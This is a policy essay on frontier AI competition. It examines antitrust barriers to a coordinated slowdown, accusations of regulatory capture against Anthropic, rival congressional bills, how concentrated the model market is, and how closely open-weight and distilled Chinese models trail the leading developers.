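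In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that auditors without government backing would be independent. He discusses Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, desks and access like those of Anthropic's employees. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic can pay around $400,000. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and that evaluators who earn as much will probably depend on people invested in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. If Karpf is right, audits under the accord would do little for safety, but they would also do little to keep out competitors,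 who could easily satisfy a lenient auditor.

### The case for slowing down together

Many people who work on frontier AI want the option of slowing down. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

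In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two developers earn $50 billion each if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. A disaster would cost each of them $100 billion, and its probability is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 30% if both race. Their earnings minus the expected cost of a disaster, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

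| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 45 each | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| **A races** | A gets 65, B gets 5 | 20 each |

If company B slows down, company A gets 65 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and 5 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 20 each, although each would have got 45 if both had slowed down. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an executive can sincerely want a slower race and still keep racing. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, each laboratory may also believe it is more careful than its competitors, which gives it another reason to continue.

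Amodei's plan for pacing includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, with limits on the rate of progress. In September he warned that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Antitrust law may also hinder more modest cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of prosecution may deter developers from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even where this would clearly do good.

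A public rule could resolve the dilemma without an agreement between the companies. In the example, a rule that cost a racing company more than $20 billion would make slowing down the better choice whatever its competitor did. Neither company would need to negotiate with the other or get an exemption.

### How a slowdown could freeze the ranking

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Critics of an exemption fear that if the leading companies can legally discuss how fast to develop models and when to release them, they could also divide the market and preserve their current ranking.

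A slower race would save the companies a lot of money. If five developers each spent $20 billion a year on research and agreed to halve that spending, and customers kept paying the same amount, each developer would gain $10 billion a year. They could profit from such a deal even if AI were perfectly safe, so their willingness to sign one is weak evidence of their motives.

A limit on the speed of progress could also protect the leader's position. Suppose that the leading model scores 100 on some scale of capability and a rival's scores 50, and that no developer may more than double its score in a year. After *t* years at the limit, the two scores are

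100 × 2ᵗ and 50 × 2ᵗ

and the leader is still twice as good. Without the limit, the rival could have invested more or had a better idea and overtaken it. A fixed ceiling would work differently. If nobody could go above 200, the leader would get there in one year and the rival in two, and then they would be level.

The same speed limit that could entrench the leader commercially could also make it less dangerous. Cotra worried that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. If a rule kept capability from growing that fast, the gap would stay small, which could keep the leader from becoming powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else.

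Whether a pact would entrench anyone also depends on who has to obey it. If only the signatories slowed down, outsiders such as the Chinese open-weight developers would catch up, and the pact would probably collapse, as cartels often do when newcomers can enter the market. The leaders would be much safer if a law bound newcomers as well. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Even if they are sincere, the combination is riskier for competition than an exemption alone, because regulation could create the barrier to entry that a private pact lacks.

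### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. Joint safety tests would probably get this more lenient treatment. A promise not to release a better model before a certain date is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to limit what customers can buy.

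Good intentions may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is bad for the public.

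Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paid subscribers. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement, but a lawsuit during the debate is likely to make company lawyers more cautious.

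There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. A former general counsel of the FTC, writing for the Mercatus Center, notes that the US antitrust agencies have withdrawn their guidelines from 2000. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to issue new ones.

Most antitrust specialists also seem to want guidance. Hardly any of those questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favoured a special exemption from Congress. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the group itself, so the result is not a survey of the profession. Several of the specialists suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such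 a letter could approve joint testing and leave out release dates.

Congress could also protect particular kinds of cooperation. Another article in Lawfare proposes safe harbours for safety work, or a law modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that a group of senators at one stage in 2026 secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Most safety work may not need new laws. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave the companies more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

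None of these narrower measures would clearly permit the companies to agree to slow down, which is what the strongest supporters of pacing want. The companies could instead ask Congress to limit the speed of AI development. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together, and a company that obeys a statute is not making a private agreement with its competitors. Congress would then set the limit, and voters could hold its members responsible.

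### The capture charge against Anthropic

Anthropic has asked for regulation more insistently than any other leading developer, and critics on both the left and the right have accused it of acting in its own interest. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Sacks's complaint, which refers to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) claims more bluntly that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

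Kahn replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true, but a thriving industry can still have very few competitors. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, and a new manufacturer has to spend years getting its first jet certified.

Karpf makes a more careful case. He believes Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make every company adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses. This would raise its rivals' costs but not its own.

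Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top", in which its example pushes other companies to behave better. Amodei wrote in November that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, and it has adopted the voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model to build a stronger one. But Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company. His safety strategy therefore gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, as its shareholders also do.

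A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still make people safer. A law that forced careless airlines to maintain their planes properly would help their more careful rivals, and it would also protect passengers. Similarly, compulsory tests that caught a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon would protect people even if the tests cost Anthropic less than they cost its rivals. But the tests could also drive a safe newcomer out of business, however sincere Amodei's motives. Critics who show that Anthropic would profit still have to show that the rule is unnecessary, or that a rule with less effect on competition would work as well.

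Anthropic's own draft legislation complicates the charge. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

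Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. It was also weaker than the proposal in Amodei's summer essay, under which the government would authorise and inspect any private evaluators. A company trying to burden its competitors with paperwork would probably not have drafted the bill this way, because unlicensed evaluators should be cheaper and easier to find, and the court hearing would protect a start-up as much as Anthropic. The bill fits better with the other kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules for everyone. Most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were more worried about this kind.

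In November, Amodei published an outline for stronger legislation that adds embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and measures to pace development across the whole frontier. The speed limits could slow Anthropic, which describes using AI to accelerate its own research as central to its plans in its prospectus. They could also keep Anthropic in the lead if they held every company to the same rate of progress.

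### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three focus on frontier AI, not on ordinary start-ups that build products on someone else's model. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ more in who would set the standard developers must meet.

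| Proposal | Whom it covers | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Frontier developers | No binding federal safety standards, and states can keep stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers that want to release an advanced model | The federal government, which must approve the release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers, including their work before release | The federal government, with its own evaluators inside the companies and the power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

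Trahan's bill would leave developers the most freedom to choose their own safety methods, but a newcomer might have to follow different rules in different states. Schiff's bill would come closest to a licence. The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem Karpf describes, of evaluators who depend on the company they evaluate, because its evaluators would work for the government. But its growth limits could keep the companies in their current order if officials didn't let those behind the leader grow faster.

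## Whether competition keeps power spread out

Rules and deals that favour the leading developers matter much less if customers can leave a leader as soon as a rival sells a better or cheaper model. There is good reason to think they can. OpenAI had the best model for most of 2023, but by the summer of 2026 it earned less than Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Google is now winning customers from Anthropic. A programmer can often switch models by changing one line of code, and jobs that needed the best model in spring can go to a much cheaper one by winter. Amazon, Meta and well-funded start-ups keep releasing new models. On this view, a developer that overcharged customers or tried to dictate to a government would soon lose business to rivals, whatever deals it had made with officials.

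### How long a leader stays ahead

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

However, the model that takes the lead often comes from the developer that already held it, so the lead was much more stable by company than the seven-week median suggests. By Epoch AI's dates and scores, OpenAI led from 10 June 2025 until the data end in June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

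The gap was also very small. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 164, though Fable was ahead in software engineering. The top score rose by about 1.3 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace a two-point gap equals about six weeks of progress.

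The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similarly close race in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on its index and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models between them, and Google's best scored 50. But no model led on all nine tests, and six models from five companies, including Meta and China's Moonshot, each came first on at least one.

These indexes mostly compare models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI both have much stronger models that they haven't released, so two companies whose public models are six weeks apart could be six months apart when unreleased models are included.

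### Where the customers have gone

Nobody publishes reliable market shares for frontier models, so revenue is used here as a rough guide. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $30 billion, of which Anthropic's share was $9 billion. By August 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with about $65 billion of a combined $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

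That is impressive evidence against entrenchment, but power did not become much more widely spread. If these two companies were the whole market, the HHI would have been

30² + 70² = 5,800

at the end of 2025, and

62² + 38² ≈ 5,300

in August. Even a market of four developers with equal shares would have an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500, well above the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI may look bigger than it is, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. The earlier, higher figure had counted partner sales in full. The same accounting difference affects third-quarter revenue, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), puts at about $17 billion for Anthropic,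 1.7 times OpenAI's.

A disappointing model can quickly hurt a leader, as OpenAI's autumn shows. The company's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). In November it released GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. OpenAI ended the month with annualized revenue near $50 billion, where it had been two months earlier and about 20% below its own target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that partly blames the model.

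But although OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, it did not fall. Customers who disliked GPT-6.2 may have spent their extra money elsewhere, but the company kept most of its existing $50 billion in revenue. On 2 December, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users. Monthly subscribers may not follow reviews of every new model, and some have years of conversations stored in their accounts.

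OpenAI also has enough cash to survive some mistakes. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, so at that rate the money would last almost three years, even without the additional $20 billion it is struggling to raise. A start-up with only a few months' cash would be in far more trouble if its one model proved unpopular.

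Programmers switch more readily. Many use OpenRouter, which offers models from different companies through one account. After the release of Gemini 4 Neon in late November, Google's share of what OpenRouter users spent on Google and Anthropic models rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). This is good evidence that switching can be fast, but OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch. A hospital that has connected a model to its patient records, trained its staff and signed a contract can't switch in a week.

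### What a cheaper model buys

The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84%, from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 at the end of November, according to *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.

OpenRouter attributes 33% of the fall in price to customers reusing stored input, 28% to customers choosing cheaper open-weight models and 16% to a larger share of input, which costs less than output. None of these changes makes any particular model cheaper, so the fall doesn't mean that the same quality of AI became 84% cheaper. Agents repeatedly send a model the same instructions and files, and OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier.

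Total spending on the platform also rose 8.4-fold, because customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens. AI sellers can therefore take in much more money even as their prices fall sharply.

Measuring the price of a fixed level of capability requires choosing a score and tracking the cheapest model that reaches it. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, allows a rough comparison. Amazon (2026) tested it on coding tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training. Ergo passed 65% of them, at an average cost of $1.41 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which were among the best models in spring, passed 55% and 41%. By December, a buyer could therefore get better results on these tasks than spring's frontier models had achieved, at an average cost of $1.41 each.

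Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Amazon says that Ergo did the work at a tenth of the cost, which implies about $14 a task for Opus. Whether Ergo is the better bargain depends on how much human time each attempt takes up. If an attempt costs *c*, a person's time to check it costs *r*, and a fraction *p* of attempts pass, the average cost of one success is

(c + r)/p

If checking costs nothing, a success costs about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus. If checking each attempt takes $40 of an engineer's time, both cost about $63 per success. Above $40 per check, Opus is cheaper because the engineer spends less time checking failed attempts. The formula assumes that each retry has the same chance of success, which favors Ergo, since some tasks may be too hard for it.

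One programmer's experience suggests a smaller saving. *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* describes how Bien ran the same podcast transcript through Ergo and Opus to prepare notes for an episode page. Ergo cost between a fifth and a third as much as Opus but found 20 verified links, compared with 32 for Opus. Bien routinely improves the agent's instructions using Opus's suggestions, so the instructions had adapted to Opus. A competing model has to overcome this mild lock-in even when no contract prevents the customer from leaving.

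Some buyers pay a lot for a small advantage. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, but Opus cost about eight times as much per task. If customers saw the two models as interchangeable, few would buy Opus.

### How close the newcomers are

Amazon's results also indicate which kinds of work new competitors can win. The results include Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025.

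| Test | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Coding tasks from Amazon's businesses | 65.4 | 51.3 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| FrontierML, a machine-learning test | 24.5 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 6.0 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Ergo beat both leaders on DeepSWE, and the start-up came close. But on very long tasks, Opus scored about three times as much as Ergo and ten times as much as Inkling. So a newcomer can compete for a large part of the market without coming near the leaders on the long, difficult work that would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

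Other rankings also show some gap with the leading models. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the earlier Inkling models scored 25 and 26 in October on an Artificial Analysis index where the top five models scored 54 to 58. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came 32nd overall on a separate index of agent tasks, with Inkling 2 Small only four points behind.

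Some newcomers can still raise billions of dollars. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first funding round, in 2025, before it had released a model. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, raised $3 billion in its first year. But when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it raised 27 times as much as Safe Superintelligence had in that year.

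### Rivals with the same suppliers

Nvidia invested in both of these start-ups, and Google's parent company Alphabet invested in Safe Superintelligence. New developers give customers more choice, but the companies that profit from them may already supply the current leaders or own stakes in them.

Amazon, as Anthropic's supplier and part-owner, is in an even stronger position. When a customer leaves Opus for Ergo, Amazon may lose some income from Anthropic but gain a customer for its own model. It can also favour Ergo on its own chips. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo's advertised peak speeds depend on Amazon's optimised setup.

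Competition is weaker further up the supply chain. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but all three rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their most advanced ones, so a customer who switches from Claude to Gemini probably still depends on TSMC. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* contrasts the lack of lock-in among models with the strong lock-in among their suppliers. It cites a projection that AI chips would take 60% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced production processes in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025.

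This dependence gives the chip and cloud companies commercial power and gives governments a way to control the whole industry. If several developers need the same factories, an official who can restrict those factories' sales has power over all of them, however much they compete with each other.

### When a small lead could grow

Today's leads are too short to give anyone much power. That could change if AI took over AI research, as Cotra fears. If capability doubled every two weeks, even the median lead of seven weeks on Epoch AI's index would make the leader's AI about 11 times as capable as its rival's. Counting only the weeks between releases would still make the companies look close.

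Competition could lead companies to automate AI research sooner. A developer that fears losing its place has a strong reason to use its best model to develop the next one, and customers may not take their business elsewhere in response, since they benefit from the result. But if two or three companies automated their research at about the same time, each could keep the others from gaining an uncontested lead.

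The results in the table suggest that this group would be small. Developers that match the leaders on ordinary coding but do much worse on machine learning would get less help from their own AI. They might fall further behind even if they had plenty of customers.

### Gahntz's four futures

How far competition will spread power depends partly on facts about the market that nobody yet knows. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026), a senior fellow at Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, reduces them to two questions: how interchangeable models will become, and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz combines the possible answers into four scenarios. The last column of the table lists observations that would make each more likely.

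| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Does it take huge capital to build one? | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Developers with modest budgets match the leaders on hard tasks within months, and prices fall close to running costs |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | A few giants sell equally good models at thin margins, and newcomers run out of money |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general work | No | Smaller companies with their own data stay ahead for years in fields such as medicine or manufacturing |
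| Big AI | No | Yes | Each generation costs more, customers pay a premium for the best model, and followers fall further behind |

The evidence from 2026 fits the two expensive scenarios best. Leading developers are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to compute, while start-ups that have raised a few billion remain well behind on hard tasks. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) compares AI to cloud computing, where several companies may succeed, but only if they can keep investing on a massive scale. Generic AI would look more likely if Inkling's successors caught up on very long tasks without a budget comparable to the leaders'.

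Choosing between Brent Crude AI and Big AI is harder. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models score similarly, which suggests that their products are interchangeable. But the high price of Opus and the damage that one disliked model did to OpenAI's growth suggest that customers still see important differences. A price war among the top three that left them with thin margins would be evidence for Brent Crude AI. If one of them kept raising prices without losing customers, that would be evidence for Big AI.

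Different models lead in different tests, so there is some specialisation, but the leaders in Artificial Analysis's nine tests are all general-purpose models from companies with large budgets. The evidence for Specialized Frontiers would be better if a much smaller developer used hospital data to beat these models at diagnosis and stayed ahead after the large companies released new ones.

None of the four scenarios would make the industry as a whole competitive. Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in each and concludes that the suppliers of chips and compute always win. In the Generic AI scenario, for example, a hospital might choose among dozens of cheap models but still have to run the one it picks on one of three companies' clouds.

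### Low prices and political power

A customer can escape a high price with just one good alternative, but stopping an abuse of power requires somebody who can find out about it, has a reason to object and is strong enough to prevent it. Rival developers sometimes meet these conditions. They have the expertise to test one another's public models and would profit from exposing a hidden loyalty in a rival's model. If several developers had equally good AI, they could also help a government defend itself against any one company.

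AI companies can't inspect what a competitor does with a private model, and they may have no reason to object to an abuse they hope to profit from themselves. Customers may not object either if the service is cheap and works well. In the 1870s, Standard Oil came to control about 90% of American oil refining, while the price of the kerosene that families used to light their homes fell by more than half. But in 1881 the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd suggested that the company could do almost anything it wanted with the Pennsylvania legislature.

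More competition among AI companies would not necessarily protect the public from a buyer who wanted to misuse AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that if one company refuses officials' terms, they can turn to another that accepts them.

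## Whether open-weight models keep power spread out

When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, every customer lost access at once. Once a company has copied an open-weight model onto its own computers, neither the developer nor a government can switch it off remotely. Supporters of open-weight models therefore see them as the best protection against a few companies deciding who may use AI.

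### What a download transfers

Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately, train it further on their own data, remove its safeguards, or build a product on it and sell that under another name. Licences forbid some of these things, but enforcing a licence is much harder than blocking an account.

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't give its new owner the means to make one. Developers usually keep their training data private, along with most of what they learned from failed experiments. The downloaded model also stays the same unless its new owner can improve it. Teaching it the details of hospital billing is cheap, but turning it into a rival for the next frontier model would take billions of dollars in compute. A download therefore makes its owner independent only while the model is good enough for the task, which could be years for sorting customer emails and months for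 finding flaws in software before criminals do.

### What it costs to run a trillion parameters

Suppose a company wants to run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. If it stores each parameter compactly, in half a byte, the model takes up

10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. The model fits, and more than half the memory is left for the text it is working on. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs

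8 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $210,000 a year

The $3 figure is an assumption, since rents vary with contract length and how scarce chips are. The company would also need engineers, and probably a second server in case the first broke down. A university or hospital chain could afford this, but hardly any household could.

The Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026) reports that two of the largest open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, each have more than two trillion parameters. Loading either model would fill about 90% of the server's memory, leaving little for processing prompts, so in practice each needs two servers. Individuals have to use smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

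Many companies that could afford a server would save money by not having one. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 14 cents per million tokens in November. At that price, $210,000 buys 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 48,000 for every second of the year. This comparison is rough because the average covers many models and includes a lot of reused input. Still, a company that can't keep its server very busy would save money by paying a host to run the same model. That host can cut the company off, but other hosts can offer the identical model, whereas Anthropic decides who may sell Claude.

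Serving the general public costs far more. If 100 million people used the model, with 1% of them using it at any moment, and each server could handle 500 people at once, the service would need 2,000 servers and cost $420 million a year. Its owner would have to find the servers' 16,000 chips during a shortage, probably by renting them from one of the big cloud companies.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

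On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the most detailed evidence on American use of these models. Their investigation covered three companies, all of which use Chinese models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, reported in July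 that Elon Musk's SpaceX, itself a frontier developer, was going to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The leading American companies may therefore have lost more business to open models than their rivals' sales suggest.

The committees chose these three companies, so their experience can't show how common Chinese models are. Download figures cover more users but show less about what those users do. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, found that Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives by March, though many of these may be experiments that nobody uses.

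The two chairmen, both Republicans, fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese AI. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen also found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later.

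### The lag behind the best closed models

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index, then found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

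| Who measured it, and when | What they tested | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
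| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag between open models and the frontier seems to have grown by one month, but this means little because a change of method adds two months. The lag may be shrinking in cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK institute saw open models closing the gap. Overall, open models still trail the frontier but have not fallen much further behind.

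The true lag is probably longer than four months. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Epoch AI also leaves out unreleased closed models.

### Learning from the leaders' answers

Open-weight developers have stayed close to the leading companies with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored just under two points lower. Better algorithms or distillation could explain how Moonshot came this close with less compute.

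In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The teacher has to solve each problem only once, and the developer can reuse the solution. The student picks up only selected skills, and training it still takes compute.

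Distillation is generally legal and is common outside China too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), describes companies hiding behind proxy services to extract billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

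Some of the details don't support so strong a conclusion. The agencies write that DeepSeek extracted material from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025 and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September, so only later versions could have used the material. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to collect answers and polish a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to train one with more than two trillion parameters from scratch.

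China's government has rejected the accusations in public but been more flexible in private. In July, its Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that companies in both countries distil (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique, and pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese officials said privately in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing specific.

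The same official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. It isn't possible to tell from public evidence how much distillation contributed, because nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without answers from American models.

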